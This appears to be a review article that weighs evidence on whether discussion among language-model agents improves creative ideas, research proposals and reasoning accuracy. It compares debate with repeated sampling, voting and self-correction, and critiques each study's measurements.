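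There is good evidence for one part of the explanation, that procedures change the course of a conversation. The task alone explains 6.4% of the variation in maximum distance (the gap between the two most dissimilar turns), while the task and procedure together explain 47.0%. It is less clear that this change improves ideas. When only the task was controlled for, conversations with a larger maximum distance had less creative results. This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' advice to use iterative refinement when a model's conversations have a low maximum distance.

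The path analysis also leaves out progressive improvement, which came second for GPT-4.1, and the researchers observed the paths without controlling them. A direct test would keep the procedure fixed and tell some teams to change the subject often and others to stay with one theme.

### Earlier systems

Claims that discussion makes language models more creative go back to 2024. In the *LLM Discussion* experiments, Lu and colleagues ran four GPT-3.5 agents for five rounds. The researchers told the agents at the start that they were part of a team, asked them to build on one another's answers in the middle rounds, and asked for a final list in the last round. ChatGPT judged the answers, and discussion scored highest for originality on all four creativity tests. On the test that asked for uses of everyday objects, it scored 4.44 out of 5, against 3.73 for debate in the style of Du and colleagues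 and 3.47 for a single agent.

Human annotators saw a less consistent advantage. Their mean originality ratings were as follows:

| Test | Single agent | Debate | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 2.50 | 3.80 | 3.84 |
| Things that fit a description | 1.67 | 1.25 | 3.46 |
| Similarities between two things | 1.97 | 1.90 | 2.96 |
| Scientific problems | 2.20 | 3.00 | 2.95 |

Discussion was far ahead on two tests and level with debate on the other two. The human ratings are also flawed, because the annotators tended to favour longer answers. When asked how a donkey and a horse are alike, the agents imagined both animals as companions on space missions. This answer barely addresses the question. ChatGPT gave it 1 point for elaboration, but ten people gave it an average of 3.88.

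Su, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Many Heads Are Better Than One*, built a more elaborate system called VirSci. Its agents have the backgrounds and publications of real scientists, whose names are hidden. A randomly chosen leader invites collaborators, with some preference for past co-authors, and the team agrees on a topic. Agents propose ideas or refine earlier ones, and each idea comes with an experimental plan and the agent's assessment of its novelty and feasibility. The program keeps the three ideas the agents are most confident in. The agents compare these with similar published papers and vote for the most novel one without seeing the earlier discussion. The team then writes up the winning idea as an abstract.

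On average, VirSci scored 13.8% higher than a single-agent system for alignment with contemporary research and 44.1% higher for potential impact on it. Su and colleagues computed both scores by comparing each abstract with databases of published papers, without human or model judges. This method is objective and inexpensive, but resemblance to what other scientists later published is an odd sign of originality, because it rewards ideas that were already circulating. The models' training data may also have included some of these later papers, although Su and colleagues argue that this does not undermine the comparison.

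### Research proposals: leaders, experts and critics

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Brainstorming*, varied the make-up of the team more systematically. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, a standard model, and wrote research proposals on 20 machine-learning topics using a literature search tool. A team of three normally talked for four rounds, then one agent combined the discussion into a proposal. They compared these teams with a single agent that repeatedly reflected on its own work. Each configuration produced 1,000 proposals, which two other models, Qwen3-32B and o1-mini, scored from 1 to 10.

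| Team | Overall score from Qwen3-32B | Overall score from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.75 | 7.52 |
| Three agents, no leader | 8.21 | 7.96 |
| Three agents with a leader | 8.32 | 7.98 |
| Agents from different disciplines | 8.52 | 8.09 |
| Junior and senior agents | 8.48 | 8.09 |
| Junior agents only | 7.73 | 7.56 |

Most of the improvement that Chen and colleagues report came from having a discussion at all, although they describe the leader as a catalyst. According to one judge, a group with a leader gained 0.57 over a single agent and a group without one gained 0.46, so the leader added about 0.11. According to the other judge, the leader added about 0.02.

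They also conclude that a team needs expertise, because junior agents working together did no better than one agent alone. But all the agents ran on the same model, so a "junior researcher" had the same knowledge as a "professor" and differed only in its instructions. The result shows that telling every agent to act like a beginner can cancel the benefit of discussion, but it is weaker evidence about teams in which some agents actually have less knowledge.

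Teams with different disciplines or levels of seniority did best, whereas personas made no overall difference in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Hu and colleagues took their personas from volunteers and emphasised styles of creative thinking, but a specialist's role may be more useful for a research proposal. The two studies also used different judges. Interdisciplinary teams made their largest gain (1.57 points) in "integration depth", or how well a proposal combines different perspectives, which was one of the eight qualities that the model judges scored. A judge looking for several perspectives will naturally find more of them in the work of a physicist and a psychologist than in that of one generalist. But the same teams also gained about a point for novelty, which does not have this built-in bias.

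A small human evaluation supports the main result. Reviewers who did not know which proposals came from a discussion preferred the multi-agent proposal in 35 of 40 pairs. Chen and colleagues also asked two graduate students to check the model judges' scores, and the average error was below 0.5 points for each criterion. An error of that size is comparable to the gain from discussion. Random errors largely cancel out over 1,000 proposals, but the effect of a shared preference for a certain style of proposal would remain.

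Adding agents or rounds had little effect here too. Teams of four or five agents scored no higher than teams of three. Extending the process from five rounds to twelve raised the overall score from 7.96 to about 8.12, with novelty rising and workability falling slightly.

Critique alone has produced a weaker result. Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate 7,000 research ideas on seven topics. In their basic procedure, the model proposes an idea, criticises it and revises it. They varied the number of critics, the number of rounds and the expertise assigned to each role. They measured variety by discarding any idea whose embedding was too similar to another idea's and reporting the share that remained.

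| Procedure | Share of distinct ideas | Share of top 10 places against one self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| One idea, no critique | 0.69 | Not compared |
| One self-critique | 0.77 | Baseline |
| Three critics at once | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Three rounds of critique and revision | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Four rounds of critique and revision | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Specialist critic | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Specialist proposer | 0.81 | 0.45 |

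Critique clearly reduced repetition, and repeated rounds reduced it further, but neither clearly improved quality. GPT-4, the only judge, chose the better of two proposals at a time in a tournament. Each procedure was scored by its share of the top ten places, averaged over seven topics, and a share of 0.50 means that it matched a single self-critique. Most shares were close to 0.50 or below it. The highest was 0.55, for a specialist critic. That is about 38 or 39 of the 70 places, where 35 would be a tie, so chance could easily produce it.

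Ueda and colleagues conclude that more varied critics make proposals more feasible, but the tournament measured overall preference, not feasibility. They also did not compare the quality of critiqued and uncritiqued ideas, so the experiment cannot show how much the first critique helped. The experiment does show that extra critics and rounds add variety within a set of ideas without making the best ones noticeably better.

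None of these judges, human or model, saw a proposal carried out. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI tools for research, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that generated ideas can look promising but get weaker when someone implements them. A discussion might make a proposal more convincing without making the research better.

### Which part of the structure helps

*Structured Creativity Methods for Multi-Agent LLMs*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests three methods designed for human groups. In brainwriting, participants write down ideas, pass them on and build on the ones they receive. The Disney method takes a group through the roles of dreamer, realist and critic. The Double Diamond widens and narrows the search twice, first to define the problem and then to solve it. The paper tests each method both with four separate agents and with one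 model that simulates all the roles. It also includes two baselines and uses three generator models and five tasks, which makes 120 combinations. Five models rated each combination, giving 600 ratings, and there were no human judges.

Brainwriting with four agents scored highest for originality. Neither the Double Diamond nor the Disney method, which assigns a critic, significantly improved originality, and usefulness did not differ significantly between any of the conditions. The experiment had only 15 combinations of model and task per condition, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Its results are still consistent with the GPT-4.1 results, in which open conversation helped little and procedures that made agents work on a shared idea helped much more.

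A single model that simulated the whole brainwriting group achieved roughly 70% of the originality gain. This supports using structure but weakens the case for using several agents. Much of the benefit seems to come from returning to earlier ideas and building on them, which one model can do alone if instructed to.

Agents may also benefit from seeing less of one another's work. *LLM Review* (2026) introduces blind peer review for creative writing, which deliberately restricts the information that passes between agents. On a set of science-fiction writing tasks, this procedure outperformed the other methods, and small models that used it did better than larger models working alone. The evaluation combined model judges, human annotators and rule-based measures of novelty. This result seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that agents draft better ideas when they can see what others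 have written. The instructions may explain the difference. Hu and colleagues told their agents to produce something different from the ideas they saw, so those ideas showed them what to avoid. Without such an instruction, an agent may treat another's work as a model to follow.

A simple change of wording can have a large effect even without discussion. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of prompting a model for new ideas. Plain requests to "think outside the box" raised novelty more than elaborate methods such as TRIZ and SCAMPER, which lead an inventor through a set of principles or questions. This complicates the GPT-4.1 results, because the most successful procedures also contained the strongest requests for novelty. Iterative refinement prompts agents on every turn for an idea more creative than the existing ones, and progressive improvement instructs them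 to produce radically novel ideas and put usefulness second. Open discussion contains no such request beyond the general task instructions, and it barely raised novelty. Hu and colleagues did not give a single agent the same repeated requests, so their results cannot separate the effect of exchanging ideas from the effect of repeatedly asking for novelty.

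## The case that interaction makes ideas more alike

When an agent reads another agent's proposal before writing its own, that proposal becomes part of its context, and it may adopt the same framing, assumptions and even wording. Some researchers therefore argue that agents that keep reading one another's proposals explore fewer possibilities as a group than they would separately, even if every idea they produce looks good.

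The results in favour of discussion do not rule out that it makes ideas more alike. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, judges scored one idea per team, and one team's excellent idea may be nearly the same as another's. That is harmless for a company that needs a single idea, but a research funder that wants to back twenty projects gains much less from twenty versions of one plan. If they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, they will all fail.

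The most detailed evidence comes from *Diversity Collapse*, by Chen and colleagues. Their earlier experiment, *Beyond Brainstorming*, had found that discussion improved research proposals. *Diversity Collapse* examined how much the proposals differed from one another.

### Measuring variety

The study covers more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 machine-learning topics, such as robotics and causal reasoning. In most settings, three agents running on DeepSeek-V3 talked for four rounds, and one of them then wrote a proposal. Each setting had 50 sessions per topic, which gave 1,000 proposals. No group could see what another group had written.

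Variety here means how much the final proposals differ from session to session. Agreement within a group does not reduce it. If 50 groups each settled on a different idea, the set would be as varied as possible. Variety falls only when separate groups move towards the same ideas, which could happen if interaction strengthens tendencies that all copies of a model share. Chen and colleagues call the cause "structural coupling", meaning that the more closely agents coordinate, the more alike their thinking becomes.

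Their main measure is the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct ideas in a set. Suppose a set has three proposals, two of them identical and the third unrelated. The table of similarities is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing the table by three gives eigenvalues of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the score is

exp(−⅔ log ⅔ − ⅓ log ⅓) ≈ 1.89

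The result is a little below 2 because one of the two ideas takes up most of the set.

Proposals on one topic share so much vocabulary that an embedding model gives every pair a fairly high similarity. If every pair among 50 proposals had a similarity of 0.815, the set would score about 3.25, even though no two proposals were closer to each other than to the rest. The actual score was close to that, at 3.09, in one setting where the average similarity was 0.815. The scores are therefore better for comparing settings than for counting ideas, because a score of 3 does not mean that a reader could sort the proposals into three groups.

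### Students, experts and leaders

Chen and colleagues compared five types of group that differed in the agents' roles. Each Vendi score below is calculated from a type's proposals on all 20 topics combined. The other columns show ratings from 1 to 10 for a sample of 60 proposals per type.

| Group | Vendi score | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three first-year PhD students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
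| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Senior, mid-career and student researchers | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Three senior researchers without distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The student groups produced the most varied proposals and the interdisciplinary experts the least varied, but the order for quality was the reverse. DeepSeek-V3 rated the quality of its own proposals, and the study's human experts compared the sets only for variety.

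Chen and colleagues argue that the experts' small advantage in quality, 0.62 points out of 10, does not make up for such a large loss of variety. But the two scales are not comparable. The quality ratings are tightly bunched, so the 0.62-point gap is about one and a half standard deviations. Although the experts' set was the least varied, the judge rated its individual proposals the most novel, well above the students'.

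The experts' low Vendi score has another likely cause. Their disciplines were AI, biology and medicine for every topic, even those that have little to do with biology or medicine. This would tend to give proposals on all 20 topics the same biomedical themes, and "clinical" and "biological" were among the most common words in the experts' titles. When the researchers calculated the score separately for each topic and averaged the results, the students scored 2.76 and the experts 2.20, which reduced the students' lead from 74% to 25%.

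Seniority itself does not seem to reduce variety either. In another test, Chen and colleagues had all agents speak as equals and changed only their supposed seniority and the tone of their instructions. Senior agents scored 3.02 for variety within topics and junior agents 2.89. The researchers conclude that expertise narrows the range of ideas only when it comes with a hierarchy.

The transcripts show how a leader can have this effect. In one session on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, the leader told one collaborator to discuss exploration and the other to discuss scaling. Both kept to their assignments, and the final proposal combined the two topics. In a group without a leader, a student opened a discussion of causal reasoning by asking how to test a causal model when nobody knows the true causes, a question nobody had assigned. Collaborators opened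 with phrases such as "Building on…" in about 61% of the sessions with a leader, and openly disagreed in fewer than 1%.

But the instructions required much of this behaviour. The leader had to assign each collaborator a subject, and the collaborators had to follow its assignments. The transcripts are good evidence that dividing up the work in advance can narrow a discussion, but weak evidence that agents defer to a leader without being told to.

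The results for leaders are also unclear. Within topics, groups with a leader scored 2.29 and senior groups without one scored 3.09. Groups with a leader still scored lower when the researchers made the model's word choices more or less random. With all topics pooled, however, groups with a leader scored higher, at 6.93 compared with 5.57. Another comparison in the paper implies a within-topic score of only 1.66 for the groups without a leader, which would put them below the groups with a leader within topics too. That number matches the paper's score for groups running on GPT-5.1, so it may be an error.

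All five types are groups of interacting agents. The comparison can show that some forms of interaction lead to more varied proposals than others, but it includes no agents working alone, so it cannot show how much interaction reduces variety.

### Larger groups

Chen and colleagues also increased the group size from three agents to seven. Diversity per agent, measured as the Vendi score divided by the number of agents, fell from 1.03 to 0.47. They interpret this to mean that the added agents mostly repeat what others have already contributed.

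Diversity per agent falls mainly because the score is divided by the number of agents. The average within-topic score rose slightly, from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven, and it rose in 17 of the 20 topics. Had it stayed at 3.09, diversity per agent would still have dropped to 0.44. A group of any size also submits only one proposal, so there is no reason to expect 50 proposals from seven-agent groups to be more than twice as varied as 50 from three-agent groups. The result shows that each extra agent adds little variety, but not that extra agents make the proposals more alike.

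### Writing alone first, or in subgroups

If reading others' work causes convergence, restricting what agents read should prevent it. Chen and colleagues tried two such restrictions. In the first, modelled on the nominal group technique, agents write their opening contributions without seeing anyone else's and then discuss them openly. In the second, the program randomly splits the agents into subgroups each round, and an agent sees only what has been said in the subgroups it has belonged to. A leader then reads the most recent rounds and writes the proposal.

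Discussions began with the most variety when agents wrote alone first, and criticism lasted longest when they worked in subgroups. A model rated each turn from 1 to 10, and turns that scored at least 7 counted as criticism. The scale combined disagreement with novelty, so a turn that only changed the subject could also count.

The early variety did not reliably last until the final proposals. The researchers compared a procedure in which agents first write alone with one in which they speak in sequence and see everything. The scores are averages within topics.

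| Agents | Write alone first | See everything throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers (DeepSeek-V3) | 2.67 | 3.13 |
| First-year PhD students (DeepSeek-V3) | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Interdisciplinary experts (GPT-5.1) | 2.53 | 2.82 |

Writing alone first reduced the variety of the final proposals on all 20 topics among the senior researchers, but made no clear difference among the students. The GPT-5.1 groups also tried the study's standard discussion, which scored only 1.66. Writing alone first therefore did better than one form of open discussion and worse than another. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that procedures which preserve independence "consistently yield higher diversity".

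One possible explanation is that copies of a model writing separately tend to begin with the same obvious ideas, so the later discussion starts from them in every session.

Variety can also rise within a session while it falls across sessions. Chen and colleagues found that as discussions went on, the overall direction settled but the contributions spread further around it. Suppose every group working on robotics soon decides to study robots that learn from video. Each group might then consider many kinds of video, robot and training method, so its discussion would look increasingly varied, but all 50 final proposals would still be about learning from video. Someone who watched only one of these sessions could easily overestimate the variety of ideas the system produces.

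### Groups of different models

Copies of one model have the same tendencies, so combining different models is a natural remedy. Chen and colleagues built mixed groups from DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and gave all three agents the role of a first-year PhD student. Across 20 topics, the mixed groups scored 3.40 for variety within topics, compared with 2.76 for groups using only DeepSeek-V3. The mixed groups were more varied on 19 of the topics.

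In a smaller test on five topics, mixing models raised the score of interdisciplinary groups from 2.20 to 2.94 but made no significant difference to student groups or groups with a leader. The researchers conclude from this test that student groups gain nothing from mixing models, but their larger experiment suggests that they do benefit. The larger experiment deserves more weight because it compared the same 20 topics in both conditions.

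These results support part of the case for convergence. If groups produce more varied ideas when their members run on different models, some of the similarity in single-model groups must come from the shared model. But copies of the same model tend to produce similar ideas even if they never communicate, so interaction need not be the cause.

All of this evidence comes from research proposals in machine learning. Chen and colleagues also measured the normal variety of answers in physics, policy and creative writing, but did not test whether changing the form of discussion had the same effects in those fields.

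### Blind peer review

*LLM Review* applies the idea of restricted reading to fiction. Its procedure lets agents criticise one another's stories but prevents them from seeing how the others respond to criticism:

1. Three agents receive the same prompt and independently write stories of about 300 words. Each has a fixed persona, such as a humanistic or an ecological writer.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' drafts and gives specific feedback, for example on originality, characters or the imagined world.
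3. Each agent revises its own story using the feedback it received. It does not see the other agents' revised stories.

Suppose two agents have each written about a lonely robot, and a reviewer tells each that the premise is too familiar. One might turn its robot into a colony of fungi. In an open discussion, the other could read that revision and write about fungi as well. In blind peer review, it can't see the revision, so it has to come up with its own idea.

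The researchers compared this procedure with four others on 100 science-fiction prompts. A single agent wrote one story without feedback. In the teacher method, one agent advised all the writers. In debate, agents challenged one another's drafts. In open sharing, which followed the procedure of Lu and colleagues, agents repeatedly read one another's latest drafts and updated their own. All the writers ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta.

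GPT-4o rated each story from 0 to 5 on scientific concepts, logic, characters, world-building and ethical themes, and the table gives the average of the five ratings. The last column shows how much the stories differed from the most similar passage in a collection of 1,003 classic science-fiction novels, with higher numbers meaning less resemblance.

| Method | Average rating | Distance from classic science fiction |
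|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3.54 | 0.345 |
| Teacher | 3.64 | 0.393 |
| Debate | 3.74 | 0.424 |
| Open sharing | 3.84 | 0.435 |
| Blind peer review | 4.00 | 0.441 |

Blind peer review scored highest on both measures of creativity, but every multi-agent method beat the single agent, including those that let agents freely read one another's changing drafts. Open sharing alone achieved about two thirds of the improvement in ratings and almost all of the increase in distance from older fiction (0.090 out of 0.096).

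The remaining advantage of blind peer review may come from its explicit feedback rather than from preventing agents from seeing one another's revisions. Open sharing does not require such feedback. Separating the two effects would have required a version with the same feedback in which agents could also see the revisions.

The experiment also does not measure whether the three agents' stories became more alike. Three almost identical stories about fungi could all be far from classic science fiction. Blind peer review may well preserve differences between writers, as its designers intended, but a direct test would compare the agents' stories with one another.

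The ratings have weaknesses too. Single-agent stories varied much more in quality than those from blind peer review, with standard deviations of about 1.1 points compared with 0.2 to 0.3. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore come from a few very poor stories that any second draft would have improved. Nine students also rated stories, and their scores agreed moderately well with GPT-4o's. But they saw only stories from blind peer review, so there is no human comparison of the methods. Blind peer review uses about nine times as much computation as writing a single story. With three rounds of discussion, three agents did best, and adding more agents lowered the ratings on all five qualities.

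### Reading others' ideas to avoid them

The clearest evidence against keeping agents apart comes from Hu and colleagues' no-discussion teams. Among these, the interactive teams, whose agents saw earlier drafts and were told to differ from them, submitted more creative ideas than the nominal teams, whose agents drafted separately.

Each version contributed 120 ideas, split equally across four model set-ups and six tasks. The interactive teams led by 0.033, with a standard error of 0.012, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.06. The estimated lead is about a third of the gap between iterative refinement and no discussion for GPT-4.1, which is a substantial gain for a small change in how agents write their first ideas.

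Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to exposure to other agents' ideas. But the interactive agents, unlike the nominal ones, could see earlier ideas and were also instructed to avoid them. That instruction is itself a request for novelty, and most of the gain was in novelty. An agent working alone might also write something more unusual if told to skip the first idea that came to mind.

The two parts probably work together. Suppose three copies of a model independently suggest a refundable deposit on plastic bottles, leaving the team with three versions of one idea. If the second agent instead sees the deposit scheme and has to avoid it, it might suggest packaging made from seaweed, and the third agent then has to avoid both. Seeing earlier ideas could have the opposite effect if the instructions told the agents to build on them, as the collaborators in groups with a leader had to do.

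### One good idea or a varied set

The interactive teams' success is compatible with the evidence for convergence. Hu and colleagues measured the quality of the one idea each team selected, while Chen and colleagues measured how much proposals from many separate groups differed. A procedure can lead teams to select good ideas and still make proposals more alike across groups.

The ratings of the research proposals show how far apart these goals can be. The interdisciplinary experts' proposals averaged 8.50 for quality with a standard deviation of about 0.5, while the students' averaged 7.88 with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the best of ten proposals would be expected to score

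mean + 1.54 × standard deviation

This gives about 9.3 for the experts and 8.3 for the students. On this judge's scores, someone who wants a single excellent proposal should choose the group with less varied output. A more varied set does not necessarily contain a better best idea, because ideas can differ greatly in meaning but only slightly in quality.

That calculation depends on the judge being right. If a model's ratings poorly predict which projects will succeed, a funder has good reason to spread its money over different approaches, even if some receive lower scores. Variety is also more valuable when ideas are cheap to test and the funder can drop failures early.

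Telling agents to propose different ideas may improve a team's best idea without making ideas more varied across teams. If every team starts with a bottle deposit and the instruction then leads them all to seaweed packaging, each team has more ideas to choose from, but they may all submit seaweed packaging. Hu and colleagues did not report how similar the chosen ideas were across teams. Testing this would require an experiment that separately varies what agents can see and whether they are told to differ, then measures the quality of each team's best idea and the variety of ideas across teams.

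## The case that discussion adds little to reasoning beyond repeated sampling

For questions with a known answer, sampling and voting (also called self-consistency) is an alternative to discussion that takes little compute. It picks the most common of several independent answers and usually beats a single attempt. A debate also includes several attempts. Three agents speaking in three rounds, for example, produce nine responses. If that debate beats one model asked once, the gain might come from the arguments or just from the eight extra responses.

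Doubts about the value of discussion arose soon after the first debate papers. Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that a single agent with a strong prompt almost matched the best discussion method. Smit and colleagues published results comparing debate with repeated sampling around the same time. In *PACE*, a proposal for fairer tests of multi-agent systems, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) counted those comparisons and found debate ahead in only 21%. Researchers have since tried to explain this pattern and to compare the two methods using equal resources.

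### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent holds a count for each possible answer and picks an answer with a probability proportional to its count. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one is right with probability 3/5, or 0.6. In each round of debate, the agent reads its peers' answers and adds 1 to the matching count for each. Its expected new belief in the right answer is

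(a + n × p) / (a + b + n)

where a and b are its counts for the right and wrong answers, n is the number of answers it reads, and p is the average probability that a peer is right. Suppose the agent reads two answers from peers who are each right with probability 0.6. On average 1.2 of those answers are right, so its expected new belief is (3 + 1.2) / 7 = 0.6, exactly where it began.

| Peers' answers | Probability | Agent's new belief in the right answer |
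|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.36 | 5/7 = 0.714 |
| One right | 0.48 | 4/7 = 0.571 |
| Neither right | 0.16 | 3/7 = 0.429 |

The agent may end the round closer to the truth or further from it, but the average over the three cases is 0.6. Such a process is called a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. The expected value stays at 0.6 for any number of rounds. In the original version, an agent also counts its own last answer, which changes the calculation to (3 + 1.8) / 8 and still gives 0.6.

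Voting over independent answers does raise accuracy. A majority of three is right if all three agents are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If each agent is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over nine independent answers is right about 73% of the time. Most debates also end in a vote, so they keep some of this benefit, but in the model, discussion makes the vote slightly less accurate. When three agents each start with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, a vote without discussion is right 64.8% of the time. If they all read one another's answers first, the vote is right 64.2% of the time after one round and 63.9% after two. Agents that have read the same answers tend to be wrong on the same occasions, so the vote corrects fewer errors. If discussion always led to complete agreement, the vote would be right only 60% of the time, the same as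 a single agent.

Voting helps only when the right answer is the model's most likely one. With several options, the right answer can have a probability well below 50% and still win, as long as every wrong answer is less likely. But if a model has a 40% chance of choosing correctly between two options, a majority of three votes is right 35.2% of the time, and more votes lower the accuracy further. The benefit on a whole test therefore depends on how often the right answer is the model's most likely one.

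One of the two assumptions behind the conclusion about debate is symmetry, which means that an agent's belief must equal the average belief of those it reads. If the agent at 0.6 reads two peers who are each right with probability 0.9, its expected belief in the right answer rises to (3 + 1.8) / 7, or 0.69. But the stronger agents' expected beliefs fall when they read the weaker one. Choi and colleagues prove that a measure of the whole group's belief in the right answer stays level on average even when the agents differ.

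The other assumption, that each answer adds the same amount to a count however good the argument behind it, is more questionable. Suppose a right answer tends to come with a better explanation and adds 1.5, while a wrong one still adds 1. The three outcomes in the table become 0.75, 0.60 and 0.43, and the expected belief rises from 0.60 to about 0.63. If wrong answers were more persuasive, the expected belief would fall. The proof therefore shows that debate works only if agents tend to move towards the truth more than away from it, but it does not establish that real models lack this tendency.

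### Debate and voting on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested the idea with teams of five agents on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the form of debate in which every agent reads all the other agents' responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
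| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

The vote used only the agents' first answers, so it took less computation than the debate. The agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts.

For Qwen, however, voting's lead comes almost entirely from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and two-round debate was right 76% of the time. Over the other six benchmarks, both averaged about 73%. Debate did somewhat better on medicine and common-sense questions, and voting did somewhat better on school mathematics. With Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded. Du and colleagues found the opposite result on arithmetic in 2023, when debate among copies of ChatGPT beat a vote by almost 13 points. Results differ so much between models and set-ups that it is unsafe to generalise from any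 one benchmark.

Choi and colleagues tested how much steering agents towards correct answers could improve debate by keeping an agent's answer unchanged once it was correct. Average accuracy for Qwen rose to between 82% and 84%, but this is only an upper limit because the method requires the answer key. A practical substitute, in which an agent keeps its answer if it matches the majority, reached 76.3% after two rounds, which is better than ordinary debate but no better than the 76.9% from voting before any debate.

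### What counts as equal compute

A comparison at matched compute allows both methods the same number of model calls or the same number of tokens. The two are different because an agent in a debate has to read as well as write. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for how many independent samples cost as many tokens as one debate:

samples = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

In the formula, K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of one sample's tokens that the model writes (the rest are the question and instructions). The formula assumes that agents read only the previous round. For three agents and three rounds, it gives 9 + 12r. If the answer is as long as the prompt, r is 0.5 and the debate uses as many tokens as 15 samples, so comparing it with nine samples favours the debate.

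In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debate with repeated sampling on 23 open-weight models, mostly small ones. They chose such models partly because the strongest models get nearly everything right on standard tests, which leaves debate little to improve. For debate, three copies of a model talked for three rounds. For repeated sampling, a vote was taken over nine independent answers. The scores are average accuracy in percent, with 100 questions per benchmark.

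| Benchmark | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the last three benchmarks. That advantage disappeared when debate was compared with voting over nine samples, and voting was significantly better on common-sense questions. Debate and voting generated about the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total because the agents had to read one another's responses. It also took 1.6 times as long.

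Real debates can improve on their first answers. In a smaller test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% in the first round to 87.2% in the second, then stayed flat through the fifth. Ferreira and colleagues also found that agents changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, which the simplest version of the martingale theory would not predict. But in these tests, using the same number of responses for fresh attempts worked just as well.

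A technical fault initially made debate look worse than it was. Some models wrote such long responses that the transcript left no room for their next reply. They then returned empty replies, which the scoring program marked wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate appeared to be 1.84 points worse than sampling until the researchers gave the models more space, which reduced the gap to 0.06 points. Older studies that did not check for this fault may have underrated long debates.

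Combining different models did not give debate an advantage either. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4%, while voting over nine answers from the same three models averaged 89.4%. On some knowledge tests, weak models that debated beat their best member by more than 10 points, but voting produced an even larger gain. Different models did complement one another, but this helped even without discussion.

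One reason to expect debate to lose when total length is fixed is that reading messages leaves an agent fewer tokens for its own reasoning. *Think More or Read More?*, a theoretical paper from 2026, analyzes this tradeoff. Suppose an agent has 1,600 tokens left after the question and instructions. If it has to read four messages of 200 tokens each, it can write only 800 tokens of its own, while an independent agent can write 1,600. The paper proves that sampling and voting does at least as well as debate under these conditions, unless the content of the messages raises the best accuracy the agent can reach.

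### Revising an answer alone

Agents in a debate also get a second chance to solve the problem. That chance may help even if the other agents' answers do not. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the two effects by running teams of ten identical agents under three conditions:

- **Debate:** each agent reads its own last answer and those of its nine peers, then revises.
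- **Self-correction:** each agent reads only its own last answer, then revises.
- **Noise:** each agent reads reasoning about unrelated problems, then revises.

Every team answered once, revised twice, and then voted on a final answer. Self-correction used ten agents working in isolation. The tests were school mathematics with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and difficult university-level questions (MMLU-Hard). Accuracy is in percent, and the last two columns give the average tokens per problem.

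| Test and model | One attempt | Debate | Noise | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
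| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Self-correction beat debate in all six rows, although the two differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The noise condition is even stronger evidence against debate, because in five of the six rows agents did better after reading about an unrelated problem than after reading their peers' work on the problem they were solving. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated texts were still sensible worked solutions, so agents may have learned useful methods from them.

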